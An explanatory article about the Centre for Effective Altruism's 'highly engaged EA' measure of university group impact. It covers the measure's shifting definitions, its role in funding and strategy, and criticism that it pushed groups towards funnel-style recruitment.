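# The Centre for Effective Altruism's "highly engaged EA" measure of university group impact

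## What is a "highly engaged EA", and who decided who counted?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find the most effective ways to help others and then act on what they find. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a charity that supports the movement. It runs conferences and the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, and funds and advises local groups, many of them at universities. CEA describes its mission on its *About CEA* page as nurturing a community of people who think carefully about pressing problems and take "impactful action to solve them".

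From about 2020, CEA judged its work with student groups largely by how many "highly engaged EAs", or HEAs, came out of them. Roughly, an HEA is someone who understands the movement's ideas well and is acting on them, usually through a career. But between 2020 and 2022, at least five different tests had that name or a very similar one. Different people did the judging, and a student could count as highly engaged under one test but not another.

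### What a university group does in a term

By December 2022, 309 EA groups had told the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) they were active, 150 of them at universities, according to *Growth and engagement in EA groups*, CEA's write-up of its 2022 census. Most organisers are unpaid. Groups usually start a term with posters and a stall, where they tell people about the introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course of about eight weeks, not a paid post. The *CEA groups Q4 21 and Q1 22 update* reports that 105 students at seven universities finished a fellowship in a pilot scheme for new groups in autumn 2021, about 15 per group.

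Besides the fellowship, groups offer one-to-one conversations with organisers, often about careers, along with talks, socials, weekend retreats and trips to EA conferences. The *EA groups survey 2020*, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran with CEA, found that one-to-ones and discussion groups were the most common activities, although a small number of groups held most of the one-to-ones. Groups ran more than ten introductory fellowships for every advanced one. The median organiser estimated that their whole group spent 20 hours a month on organising, so most of these were small operations.

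### Why attendance was not enough

CEA could have measured groups by how many people they reached. Moss's *Local EA group organizers survey 2019* found that 14,392 people had some contact with a local group that year, 2,124 came regularly, and organisers regarded 1,498 as highly engaged. The first figure is the easiest to inflate, because a single 500-person event can greatly raise a group's total. In the 2022 census, a tenth of the groups accounted for almost half of all attendees.

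There was a deeper reason, which goes back at least to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA's 2018 strategy* (2018). CEA modelled the good a person can be expected to do as a product:

*expected good = resources × dedication × realisation*

Resources are the money, skills and useful labour a person has to offer. Dedication is the proportion of those resources that goes to helping others, and realisation is how efficiently the person uses that proportion. Because the model multiplies these terms, a brilliant graduate with no dedication contributes nothing, even after attending many talks. CEA thought that people differ most in resources but that the other two factors might be easier to influence. It also believed that EA ideas are complicated and easily distorted when people pass them on, which favours long courses and conversations over reaching large audiences.

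In its plans for 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism argued that young people are the most likely to get deeply involved because they have free time and flexible plans and are open to new ideas. It conceded that students take years to have any impact and that their values may drift in the meantime.

### The organiser's count, and Brown's 37

In its review of 2020, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) reported that the EA group at Brown University went from no "highly engaged" members to 37 within a year. CEA cited this as evidence for a grant that let an organiser, Emma Abele, run two kinds of fellowship and a series of career calls there. The group's organiser identified the 37 members.

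CEA defined a highly engaged EA in a footnote. The member had to have spent at least 50 hours on EA content, for example by reading 50 articles, listening to ten episodes of the podcast from 80,000 Hours (an EA careers organisation) and taking an introductory fellowship. EA ideas also had to have played a major role in at least one of three things: where the member donated, how they developed their career plans, or their volunteering for two or more hours a week on EA projects.

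So the organiser had a written standard for the count of 37, but it is less clear whether there was one for the count of zero. In 2019 organisers were asked how many members they "would say" were highly engaged, with no definition. Rethink Priorities replaced that question with four defined categories in 2020. If the zero dates from 2019, the two Brown figures come from different questions. Some of the rise is surely real, since a group that starts running fellowships will produce students who have put in 50 hours. But the size of the rise is one organiser's estimate, and CEA chose the case to show what its grants could do.

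Category 1 required ten hours of EA content, and Category 2 used the same criteria as the Brown footnote. Category 3 required 100 hours and a heavier commitment, and Category 4 added either a current job chosen largely on EA grounds or a significant contribution to the movement's thinking. When Rethink Priorities analysed which groups had a high share of engaged members, it counted only Categories 3 and 4 as high engagement. CEA had used "highly engaged" for the 50-hour test, so Rethink Priorities' analysis of the same survey required twice as many hours.

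### Counting hours

CEA also published counts based on hours alone, without requiring any action. Organisers reported that 892 people had spent 30 to 100 hours on content through group activities in 2020, and that 341 had spent more than 100. Only about 60% of respondents answered the engagement questions, so both totals are probably too low.

There were 864 people in Category 3 or above, two and a half times the 341 who met the test of 100 hours alone, even though Category 3 required both 100 hours and a significant step. This is probably because the two tests counted different hours. The figure of 341 covers time spent through the group in a single year, while Category 3 included podcasts and articles from any source and any year.

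In the 2022 census CEA kept the 100-hour line under the name "engaged EA". It asked each organiser to estimate how many people in the group, organisers included, "have spent 100 hours or more engaging with effective altruism content", with fellowship readings, talks, podcasts and videos as examples. EA ideas and principles must also have "played a major role" in at least one of these:

- taking the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away 10% of one's income
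- applying for specific internships or jobs
- choosing a degree programme
- volunteering six or more hours a week on EA-related projects

Finally, the person needed at least two "touchpoints" with the group in the past year, meaning events attended or one-to-ones with an organiser.

On this test, the total rose from 864 in 2020 to 2,078 in 2022, an increase of 141%. Part of that growth came from more groups answering (177, up from 133), but the mean per group still rose by about 80%, from 6 to 12 after rounding, and the median rose from 2 to 6. CEA's staff thought it plausible that deep engagement had become easier because of accessible fellowships, more conferences and a busier Forum. A change in the question may also have helped. In 2020 organisers were asked to include only members who had spent more than ten hours with the group. By 2022 two contacts were enough, so someone who had engaged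 mainly through podcasts could count after attending twice. *Growth and engagement in EA groups* warns, in an appendix note that is easy to miss, that this "engaged EA" is not the same as CEA's HEA measure.

### Understanding, action and a high bar

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) set out its own measure in its 2021 plans. It wanted students to take a significant action, by which it meant a career plan, a career change or a 10% giving pledge, based on a good understanding of EA principles. It did not set a number of hours. CEA planned to interview people about what they had done and why. It declined to rank individuals or careers, and said it would be "relatively agnostic" about people's choices as long as their understanding seemed good.

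CEA had already tried something similar on 145 members of groups with major grants in 2019. Staff judged that 86 of them had taken significant action with a good understanding. They then graded the difference the group had made in each case, based on how valuable the person's change was and how much of it CEA could attribute to the group. They rated 64 cases weak, 19 moderate and 3 strong. One person whose case was rated weak had taken the pledge and worked at an organisation close to the movement, having picked the job on EA principles. That person would look like a clear success in a count of engaged people. The later HEA definitions left out both the value of the change and the group's part in it.

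In November 2021, CEA's director, Max Dalton, gave the definition that people on the Forum went on to quote. *CEA grew a lot in the past year* (Dalton, 2021) describes highly engaged EAs (HEAs) as people who are motivated in part by impartial care for others, think very carefully about how best to help, and take some significant actions to do so, most likely through their careers. "Impartial" means regardless of nationality, birthdate or species, except where these are actually morally relevant. Dalton set "quite a high" bar for each attribute. CEA staff decided whether someone met it by interviewing them or looking for other strong evidence, such as a job at an organisation with high standards and close ties to the movement.

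The job of judging who counted had moved from organisers to CEA, but not completely. CEA's *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400% in the past year* lists, among that quarter's tasks, working with group leaders at the focus universities (which received extra CEA support) to measure how many people their programmes had helped to become highly engaged over two school years. Those leaders knew the students best, but they also had an obvious interest in the answer.

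The team behind the Campus Specialist programme, CEA's short-lived scheme for full-time staff at focus universities, defined HEAs differently, as people who had a good understanding of EA principles, showed high-quality reasoning and were taking significant actions based on those principles. "High-quality reasoning" overlaps with Dalton's "thinking very carefully", but it depends on how well someone reasons rather than on their effort. This definition left out impartial care and gave career plans as an example of a significant action.

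Outside these teams, the term spread and took on at least two looser meanings. *A model for engagement growth in universities*, by a co-founder of EA Croatia, applies it roughly to people who dedicate most of their energy to EA cause areas. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, members of the movement rated their own engagement. In the Forum thread *What is a HEA*, one participant had to ask what the letters stood for, and the reply called HEA a common metric among community builders before quoting Dalton's definition.

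Who counts as highly engaged depends heavily on the wording of the definition. *Estimates of highly engaged EA retention*, an analysis of how many such people stay involved, quoted a CEA definition of an "engaged EA" as someone who takes significant actions motivated by EA principles. A commenter pointed out that more than half of the respondents to the EA Survey would qualify. Only about 10% of them worked at EA organisations.

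### Five tests and one student

| Test | What it observes | Who judges | Cost of the check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours (2020 survey) | Hours of content, plus EA's role in donations, career plans or volunteering | Group organiser | Very low: one survey answer per group | Whether the student understood any of it |
| 100 hours (2020 survey, 2022 census) | More hours, plus a pledge, application, degree choice or heavier volunteering | Group organiser | Very low | Quality of thought; people who act after little reading |
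| Significant action (2021 plans) | A career plan or change, or a 10% pledge, with good understanding | CEA, by interview | High: a conversation with each person | Whether the plan survives graduation |
| Dalton's definition (November 2021) | Impartial care, careful thought, significant action | CEA, by interview or strong evidence such as a hire | High for interviews, low for hires | Committed people in ordinary jobs whom nobody interviews |
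| Campus Specialist version (about 2022) | Understanding, quality of reasoning, significant action | CEA's campus team, with help from group leaders | High: someone must assess reasoning | Motive; how far the judge's own views colour the verdict |

None of the five criteria directly measures how good the person will be at the work, and critics later objected to this omission. However, being hired by a demanding organisation is indirect evidence of ability.

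Hannah, an invented student, is in the second year of an economics degree. She spends 20 hours on the introductory fellowship, 15 at a retreat, 5 at talks and 20 listening to podcasts at home. Because of the fellowship, she decides to aim for a job in development policy and writes a plan for getting there. She has not applied for anything yet. She chose her degree before she had heard of EA, and she has not signed a pledge.

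Her organiser can count her under the 50-hour test, because she has ten hours more than it requires and a career plan is enough action. She fails the 100-hour test on both hours and action. Under the 2021 plans she passes if an interviewer finds that she understands the principles behind her choice, and suppose that she does. Dalton's definition is harder to apply. It sets a high bar for significant action, a plan alone is weak evidence of that, and no employer has vouched for her, so she probably fails, though another interviewer might pass her.

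The Campus Specialist team would count her plan as an action, so its decision depends on her reasoning. If she can explain the case for development policy accurately but has no idea what evidence would change her mind, she fails on reasoning, even though she passed on understanding earlier.

If she then listens to 40 more hours of podcasts over the summer and applies unsuccessfully for an internship she heard about in one of them, she passes the 100-hour threshold. Her reasoning may not have improved at all, and an interviewer who rejected her in the spring could fairly reject her again.

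## How did the count shape CEA's strategy and spending?

In 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) divided its work into recruitment, retention and risk reduction. Its recruitment target was 125 people at roughly the level of Hannah, who has a career plan and a decent grasp of the principles, and students were the main audience. For retention, CEA wanted people who were already highly engaged to spend 30% more time on its content and make 30% more new connections. Risk reduction meant handling problems such as bad press and harmful behaviour in the community, and CEA set no head count for it.

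CEA arrived at 125 by estimating how many people had met the standard in 2019, adding about 30% for growth, and then raising the figure for the groups it most wanted to reach. One reader of the plans thought 125 was low, because Giving What We Can had collected three times as many pledges in a two-month drive, and because CEA's recruitment budget of about $2.5 million meant each recruit would cost $20,000. CEA replied that its standard was more demanding than a pledge. It expected most people to need more than 100 hours of engagement, as well as careful career planning and some action on the plan. It also thought $20,000 would be a good deal, because the lifetime value of a single pledge might be around $73,000.

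Recruitment took the largest share of CEA's $5.6 million baseline budget for 2021. Community Building Grants, which pay people to run groups, received $1.29 million, and other support for groups received $523,000. Together they made up about a third of the budget, although some of the money went to city and national groups.

The target also helped CEA notice a problem that a count of participants would not have shown. The number of people taking part in a fellowship rose from 310 in the last quarter of 2020 to 1,082 in the first quarter of 2021, partly because of better record-keeping. But CEA (2021) also reported a gap between finishing the introductory fellowship and taking significant action. It responded by testing a career workshop with four university groups, updating the more advanced fellowship and funding student projects.

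### Choosing the universities

CEA had declined to rank individuals or careers, so it tried to find able people by choosing where to look. CEA (2021) described its new strategy as less about identifying exceptional individuals than its pre-2018 approach, and more about "targeting promising populations". No definition of an HEA includes ability, but ability still influenced which campuses CEA chose.

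In mid-2021 CEA listed 17 focus universities: 13 in the United States, three in Britain, and the University of Hong Kong. It chose them mainly for their record of producing highly influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists. It gave less weight to rankings, the growing influence of a region, and the record and plans of the existing EA group.

Several people on the Forum disliked the list. One pointed out that about a third of Nobel prizes had gone to people who were undergraduates outside the world's top 100 universities, and that large American state universities have honours colleges full of strong students. Another said that French and German students face a harder route into the listed universities than British or American students. A supporter of the list replied that the other two-thirds of the prizes came from 100 of some 30,000 universities,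 so although talent exists in many places, an organiser meets more of it per hour at a few of them. That is a fair argument, though it is weaker for deciding where to send the fifth organiser than the first.

By autumn 2021, 13 of the 17 universities had at least one funded organiser for the school year, up from six the year before, according to CEA's *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400% in the past year*. CEA partly credited another team, which had encouraged people to apply. CEA had approved 24 applications that quarter for a total of 7.4 full-time equivalents (FTEs), an average of less than a third of a full-time job per grant. In mid-November the 17 universities had about 17 FTEs in total from all funders. Cambridge had 3.5, while Caltech, Princeton and Hong Kong had none. CEA believed that any of the groups could absorb at least two.

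CEA and the group leaders began their two-year count of new HEAs at these universities that same autumn.

### The case for full-time staff

In December 2021 CEA launched the Campus Specialist programme, which replaced Community Building Grants at universities. CEA would employ specialists for at least two years, and those in the US with no work experience would start at $66,900 to $80,000. Each specialist would build a "Campus Centre" with an office and a full-time team. CEA wanted at least a dozen centres by 2024, and hoped each would help at least eight people a year begin a career focused on the world's most important problems. The team also used eight as its benchmark for new HEAs per specialist.

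CEA thought top campuses were already meeting the benchmark of eight HEAs a year, producing eight to ten before subtracting those who would have become highly engaged anyway. The plan was more ambitious in the number of campuses it covered. A dozen centres at the benchmark would produce 96 HEAs a year, about three-quarters of CEA's whole recruitment target for 2021.

Much of the evidence for the programme came from a survey of 217 people that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EA work, ran in autumn 2020. Most of them were involved in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future. On average, respondents had first heard of EA or related ideas at age 20. When they listed the few things that had most affected their impact, they mentioned EA groups more often than any of the other 33 influences Open Philanthropy looked for. University groups accounted for roughly two-thirds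 to three-quarters of the impact from all groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for about half.

CEA quoted these results in its launch post but omitted a less flattering one. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, reported that groups and discussion platforms together received only 10–20% of the total credit, while organisations received 60–70%. A later analysis from Open Philanthropy gave EA groups 6–7%, which leaves student groups with perhaps 4–5%. These findings are compatible with the ones CEA quoted, because a person can name their student group as one of a few big influences and still owe most of their path to other things. A 5% share could be excellent value if groups are cheap, but CEA was proposing to make them much more expensive.

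Rose also said that the survey is "primarily data about success stories". Open Philanthropy invited people it already thought promising, so it learned little about students who came to a group and drifted away, or who found it off-putting. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. The four leading groups were also older than many of the others. The survey is decent evidence that student groups have started some valuable careers, but much weaker evidence of what a salaried organiser would add at Princeton.

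In a reply to comments on CEA's November 2021 update, Dalton said the survey had helped convince him to start expanding CEA's staff that year.

### HEAs per member of staff

The Campus Specialist team described its "guiding star" as working out how to create the most HEAs per full-time-equivalent staff member. CEA was using this ratio across the organisation. It planned to use it to compare the focus universities with its lighter programme for other universities, and expected the comparison to inform decisions such as whether to add more focus universities.

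The ratio divides by staff time, not money. An organiser who pays an events company to run a retreat therefore scores better than one who spends a week organising the same retreat, even if hiring the company triples the cost. This fits how CEA saw its constraints. Dalton thought the main obstacle to creating more HEAs was finding and coordinating talent, and probably not funding.

The count also helps explain how much CEA was prepared to spend. According to the launch post, applicants could be managing a multi-million-dollar budget within three years. When a commenter asked what the money was for, the team suggested large retreats, co-working space, scholarships, seed funding for student projects and salaries for a team of ten. One group already wanted to spend about $1 million a year. The team was "pretty confident" that CEA would fund a specialist who had a good use for $3 million a year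 in 2025.

$3 million is more than half of CEA's baseline budget for 2021. At eight HEAs a year, it works out to $375,000 each, nearly 19 times the $20,000 the earlier reader queried. This figure overstates the cost somewhat, since a campus with so much money would presumably aim for more than eight, and some of the spending would benefit people elsewhere. Another commenter, from the student giving organisation One for the World, supported the programme but worried about putting so much money into a new idea without a track record, because it could become dominant on campus even if it turned out to be mediocre.

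### Ten people at $2 million a year

To see why CEA thought such budgets could be worthwhile, it helps to work through its estimate of what a good specialist achieves. CEA assumed ten highly engaged graduates a year, each creating $2 million of additional value a year over a 40-year career, and discounted future value at 20% a year. At that rate, value created a year from now is worth 1/1.2, or about 83%, of the same value today. One year's cohort is therefore worth:

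*10 × $2 million = $20 million a year*

*$20 million × (1 − 1.2⁻⁴⁰) ÷ 0.2 ≈ $100 million*

CEA's footnote gives about $80 million but doesn't show the calculation. CEA most likely counted each year as worth 80% of the year before, with the first year also discounted to 80%. The series 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on adds up to almost exactly 4 over 40 years, and 4 × $20 million is $80 million. The standard formula would give the same answer if the careers began after a delay of a little over a year.

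The gap between $80 million and $100 million is small compared with the effects of delay and counterfactuals. CEA said the graduates would take some time to reach their most impactful work, and that adjusting for what would have happened anyway "would reduce the impact several-fold". It gave no number for either, so the table uses a fourfold cut as an illustration.

| Years before the value starts | Present value of one cohort | After a fourfold cut for counterfactuals |
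|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $25 million |
| 1 | $83 million | $21 million |
| 2 | $69 million | $17 million |
| 5 | $40 million | $10 million |
| 10 | $16 million | $4 million |

At a 20% discount rate, the first ten working years supply 84% of a career's value. The estimate therefore falls only a little if someone leaves the movement at 45, but a lot if they spend their twenties getting a doctorate and looking for the right job.

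The weakest input is probably the $2 million figure. It is based on a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours that a person in one of the most impactful roles creates millions of dollars of value a year. But a student can count as highly engaged by reasoning well and having a career plan, and many people with good career plans never get such a role. CEA's calculation treats all ten students as if they do. If instead three of the ten get such a role after five years and the other seven contribute little, the cohort is worth about $3 million after the same fourfold cut, which is what CEA was willing to consider spending on one campus in one year.

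A specialist on an ordinary salary with a modest budget could still easily meet the bar under those more pessimistic assumptions. But the case for the multi-million-dollar programme depended on how many HEAs ended up in exceptional jobs, and CEA could not learn that from the count for years.

CEA also wanted the post to attract applicants, and this shows in how it presented former organisers. One commenter objected that the post listed their impressive jobs as if organising had led to them, when enthusiasm and hard work could explain both the organising and the jobs. CEA agreed that it should have been more careful.

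### Why 40% a year, and no faster

Dalton's best guess in November 2021 was that the number of highly engaged EAs should grow by roughly 40% a year, faster than in previous years. He thought much slower growth would leave the movement too small for the problems it wanted to address, some of which might have deadlines within a decade or two.

He didn't want the community to grow faster because people learn some of the important things through apprenticeship, such as a junior job, a mentor or a series of internships. These things included habits like questioning one's own beliefs, being open about one's reasoning and discussing disagreements collaboratively. If newcomers need a couple of years before they can train others, the community can only grow so fast without losing those habits.

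The arithmetic supports Dalton's view reasonably well. A community growing 40% a year nearly doubles every two years. If nobody leaves and training takes two years, it has about one apprentice for each experienced member. At 100% a year it would have three, which is a lot of mentoring for experienced members to do alongside their jobs. Dalton thought audiences for introductory material or effective giving could grow faster because they need less mentoring.

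When a commenter asked for research on the value of HEAs, Dalton said that some existed but that it was not his to share. Outsiders therefore could not check the valuation behind CEA's growth plans, apart from a rough estimate that CEA published a month later.

### Did a group's count decide its grant?

CEA does not seem to have published a rule tying a university group's grant to the number of HEAs it produced, but its published criteria gave organisers reason to think that such results mattered.

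CEA came closest to setting a funding rule before the HEA measure existed. When CEA (2018) made its first 22 offers of Community Building Grants, worth $623,000, it announced a primary metric for judging them. In the first year it would count group members who applied for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas and reached at least the interview stage. After that it would count members who went on to work in those areas. Successful groups would have their funding renewed, but CEA set no threshold for success. It also warned that the metric could lead organisers to push members towards jobs that did not suit them, use risky large-scale outreach, or stop questioning whether career changes were the right goal. To reduce these risks, CEA promised to consider other outcomes case by case.

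By mid-2021 the criteria were looser. CEA would consider an organiser's past work and plans, how engaged or promising the group's existing members were, and the chance of producing more people like them. Two of these criteria involved engagement, but CEA gave no threshold or weighting for it. That autumn, CEA said its bar had risen because more students were applying, so some grants it had made that summer might no longer be competitive.

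CEA added Brown to the focus universities in 2021 because of its group's "sustained strong track record". The group had reported going from no highly engaged members to 37, and CEA had publicised that result. The increase probably influenced the decision, but CEA did not say which results it had in mind.

In 2021 CEA restricted Community Building Grants outside universities to 16 cities and countries, which it chose because they had the largest numbers of highly engaged EAs. It estimated these numbers from sources such as the EA Survey and attendance at virtual events. Nine of the 16 already had a grant. Groups elsewhere had to apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund, a separate grantmaker. One commenter asked why CEA would concentrate on communities that were already doing well when Austin or Warsaw might have as much potential as Stockholm or Prague. CEA agreed that they might, but wanted to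 make sure that places with many engaged people had paid organisers first.

This use of the count gave places credit for the engaged people who lived there, regardless of who had recruited them. A graduate who got involved at Oxford and moved to Berlin added to Berlin's case for a grant. CEA also tracked the share of HEAs who had a funded organiser in their city, which it reported was unchanged at 36% at the end of 2021. An internal analysis, which CEA did not publish in full, found that EA Israel had about as much impact as EA Oxford. This is some evidence against concentrating so heavily on universities, though it compares only two strong groups.

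University organisers had less information about how they were judged. In its launch post for the Campus Specialist programme, CEA apologised for several faults in the old grants, including that some grantees had felt they could lose their income and a meaningful career if they failed to meet "certain opaque standards". CEA meant to fix this with two-year employment, which would have made organisers more secure, but it still did not publish the standards.

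### The programme closes

CEA ended its focus university programme in 2022, including the Campus Specialists and their part-time internships. The head of its groups team called this a tactical shift and "not a signal about impact". CEA said it mainly wanted to narrow its work. It had been trying to serve focus universities, new university groups, and city and national groups all at once, and thought it was serving the focus universities least well.

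Organisers' ratings supported that view. In January 2022 CEA surveyed some full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford, who rated the usefulness of its services at 4.2 out of 7 on average, and that of services from other organisations and individuals at 5.1. Organisers at less developed focus university groups gave 4.8 to CEA's services and 5.4 to the others. The gap is weak evidence, because CEA had split its own support into more categories, which may have lowered its averages. By contrast, users of the accelerator programme for new groups rated it 9.1 out of 10.

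Organisers had asked for more management, but weekly remote calls with a manager were less effective than CEA had hoped. Demand for basic services had more than tripled in a year, which left little time to experiment. CEA also worried that by appearing to "own" the work with student groups, it was discouraging others from trying. Its projects took a long time to evaluate. Hiring for a Campus Centre took six months, and finding out whether a new metric for groups was helpful took at least a semester.

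In its announcement, CEA reported funding applications assessed, calls answered, retreat attendance and at least ten new part-time organisers who would not otherwise have been working. It did not report how many HEAs the focus universities had produced, in total or per FTE. The programme had been running for less than a school year, so there may have been nothing worth reporting. Still, CEA had launched the programme with a benchmark of eight HEAs a year, and publicly justified closing it with user ratings and a judgement about its own capacity.

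CEA referred organisers to Open Philanthropy for funding, which it had created two fellowships partly to provide. The University Organizer Fellowship paid part-time and full-time organisers at any university. The Century Fellowship was more selective, and offered promising people early in their careers, including a few exceptional organisers, two years of support at over $100,000 a year.

In August 2022 Bergal and Zabel, who worked on the fellowships at Open Philanthropy, explained how they chose whom to fund. Bergal looked for organisers who were truth-seeking, understood their subject or knew what they didn't understand, had adequate social skills and cared about the group. She was less keen on ambitious organisers with a weak grasp of the ideas, because they could misrepresent those ideas to more people. She thought groups did better with a small core of members and a lot of serious discussion.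 The fellowship had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers it had evaluated directly.

None of these criteria is a count of members, but Open Philanthropy still took member numbers into account. Zabel argued that raising pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth it if it raised the chance of a very strong group by five percentage points, since a median group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one. Open Philanthropy kept taking applications from EA university groups until the end of 2024, when it passed responsibility for supporting them back to CEA.

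## Did the measure push groups towards funnel-style recruitment?

In a recruitment funnel, many people hear of an idea and fewer reach each later stage of commitment. Most student societies work a bit like this, because most people who visit a stall never come back. But critics of EA groups complained that organisers were steering students towards the final stage because CEA counted the students who reached it.

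*A model for engagement growth in universities*, by the co-founder of EA Croatia, is the clearest example of an organiser treating the count as a goal. It proposed that groups maximise the number of HEAs because a few highly engaged people seemed to produce most of the movement's value. In this model, engagement spreads by contact, so a group should surround a few "promising people" with HEAs until the newcomers become highly engaged themselves, and then invite the next few. HEAs should make up at least 30% of the people at any social and 70–90% at a retreat. The model treated fellowships mostly as a way to get people reading and to find promising students, whom organisers could sort into activities "further in the funnel".

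The author had seen this work when HEAs from Stanford and Brown visited Cambridge, Massachusetts, at the start of an autumn term. The visitors spent a lot of time with a few promising people, including the author, and some of those people had since become HEAs. The author also thanked Emma Abele, whose work at Brown had been publicised by CEA, for feedback on the post.

Some of the advice is uncomfortable. The author often heard people call highly engaged individuals "superhuman", and thought this helped because it made newcomers want the same status. The author also worried that if a retreat had too many newcomers, they would reinforce one another's unsound objections. Some of their objections surely are unsound, but a newcomer outnumbered at least two to one by HEAs would struggle to tell which. But the author also asked for high standards of reasoning, warned against growing too fast and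 was "not very certain in anything". One commenter feared that these socials would feel like a "cool kids club" to everyone else, and suggested one-to-one mentoring as a compromise.

The author did not mention CEA's targets or grants. The argument for counting HEAs was that a few people matter most, which is also roughly why CEA chose the measure. An organiser who believed this could have made the same plan even if CEA had not counted HEAs.

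The Centre for Effective Altruism gave organisers a milder version of the same advice. In guidance last updated in October 2023, it told them to focus on deeply engaging their most committed members rather than influencing a few choices made by many people. It also said that it did not advocate pushing people into specific careers. The two instructions are compatible, but the first is much easier to follow. An organiser can see who the committed members are, while an enthusiastic careers conversation can turn into pressure without either person noticing. The guidance came after the two best-known criticisms of student groups, so it may partly be a response to them.

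### The Goodhart argument

Theo Hawking published *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* on the Forum in May 2022. It drew 132 comments and has 595 points in the Forum's *Effective altruism groups* listing. Hawking's argument relies on Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Hawking argued that it is fairly easy to tell whether someone is an HEA but very hard to learn about the people a group has driven away. A pushy group can therefore see the benefits of being pushy but will miss most of the harm to itself. Someone who leaves after an introductory talk doesn't have to tell the organisers why, and is especially unlikely to do so if the organisers seemed too zealous. If they then tell their most altruistic friends that EA is a cult, the organisers will almost never find out.

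Hawking did not think CEA or its funders wanted this. The people setting strategy had pictured a larger movement that had many more HEAs and also reasoned and coordinated well. Most of this was lost when they passed the goal to students who had been at university for a year or so. The students understood that they should make other people enthusiastic, and that more HEAs at the end of the year would mean they had succeeded.

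Hawking illustrates what happens next with two invented students at their first fellowship session. Alice has argued with communists and crypto enthusiasts, and she expects anyone with a prepared case to have answers she can't immediately rebut. When she disputes some assumptions, the facilitators thank her and carry on as if she had agreed. Bob has arrived at university feeling aimless and would secretly like someone to tell him what to do. He is amazed by the arguments and by the prospect of a close group of friends who share his goals. In this example, an organiser who is supposed to produce ten more HEAs will be tempted to spend the afternoon with Bob rather than Alice.

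Some invented numbers show how strong the temptation could be. Suppose Bob needs five hours of an organiser's time to become highly engaged and Alice needs 20. The median group in 2020 had about 20 hours a month for all its organising, enough for four people like Bob or one like Alice. Choosing Alice is better only if her work will be worth more than four times as much as Bob's. That is quite possible, since CEA's case for spending heavily on groups depended on a few graduates doing exceptionally valuable work. But the group's count would be four times as high if it chose people like Bob, even if Alice's work were worth a hundred times as much as Bob's.

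The preference then spreads, because organisers recruit the next organisers. Hawking imagined a method that produces ten HEAs a year, two of whom then use it themselves. If each organiser serves for one year, there will be eight organisers by the fourth year, who will produce 80 HEAs that year. The eight will probably have copied whatever the original organiser got wrong about people like Alice. Fast growth also leaves fewer experienced people to correct them. Dalton gave a similar reason for not wanting to grow by much more than 40% a year.

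### Where counting HEAs makes sense

Hawking conceded that the measure broadly suits AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes, because one person working on the problem is worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who think it sounds important but won't change jobs. In government, though, a hundred civil servants who have seriously considered EA ideas, and whom committed EAs can call for advice, might be worth more than one civil servant who belongs to the movement. Hawking did not know which was better, but pointed out that the single convert is much easier to present as a success. Hawking had the same doubt about management and entrepreneurship.

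These fields mattered because EA leaders, surveyed on what the movement lacked, had ranked government and policy expertise first and technical AI expertise only sixth. A commenter noted that the survey was nearly three years old. Hawking also qualified the concession about AI safety, arguing that the best researchers there have unusually good judgement. If so, a group that favours quick agreement could lose them while gaining more ordinary ones.

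Another commenter doubted that anyone would read CEA's advice as preferring one committed policy expert to a hundred interested ones. Organisers probably wouldn't choose the one expert if asked directly. In practice, though, they choose which students to meet for coffee, and this year's count won't include a student who will only be a sympathetic civil servant in ten years.

### Scripts and databases

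Hawking's most concrete complaint was about methods. Some organisers introduced EA by reading from a prepared script, and some recorded notes on their conversations with students in a contact database without asking the students. One organiser admitted that if a series of moves would reliably turn a new student into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" use it. A friend of Hawking's said he would run from almost any group that tried to recruit him with a speech someone else had written.

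A commenter confirmed that the scripts existed, finding one on the website of the Global Challenges Project, an organisation that supported student groups, and another in CEA's own collection of resources for organisers. Both came with some encouragement to adapt them. Other readers saw little wrong with a standard talk or with databases. They pointed out that American fraternities track who attends their recruitment events, and that student newspapers track who has written enough articles to join the staff. An organiser from outside EA said that her group also keeps notes, but asks permission first.

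Groups with no HEA target use the same tools, so the tools are weak evidence that the target caused funnel-style recruitment. Keeping secret notes is harder to defend, but CEA could count HEAs without them.

### Too little time, or the wrong target?

James, who worked at the Global Challenges Project, accepted much of Hawking's description, including that organisers favour students who agree quickly, but disputed the cause. He thought organisers did this because most of them had only a few hours a week and it is easier to talk to people who already agree. He called CEA's measure "kinda vague", said he had not met organisers who were trying hard to maximise it, and asked for examples of any who were. In his experience, most student groups were too small and chaotic to optimise for anything in particular.

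The disagreement matters because the two explanations call for conflicting remedies. If James is right, groups need more money and staff so that somebody has time for Alice, but if Hawking is right, a better-funded group with the same goal will find more Bobs. The focus universities would have been a good place to compare the explanations, because their funded organisers had more time.

James had spoken to many organisers, which gives his view some weight. But he worked for an organisation that supported them, so they may have been reluctant to tell him that they were trying to raise their count of highly engaged EAs. Another commenter had spoken to organisers who recognised the problems Hawking described but found it too awkward to tell friends at their own or other universities that they were doing harm.

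### Agreement without ability

A different objection was that the measure leaves out competence. One commenter argued that it captures only alignment, meaning how far a person shares the movement's aims, while the people who achieve most have both alignment and competence. The commenter added that a group selecting only for alignment is at best neutral about competence and at worst selects against it. The commenter suspected that community builders talked about "highly engaged" people rather than "highly engaged and very competent" ones because it sounded fairer, since in theory anyone can become highly engaged.

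This is a good objection to counts based on hours of reading and podcasts. It is weaker against CEA's later definitions, which required careful thought or high-quality reasoning, though a person can reason well about how to help others and still be a poor manager. CEA also tried to select for ability by choosing particular universities, which the commenter agreed reduced the harm.

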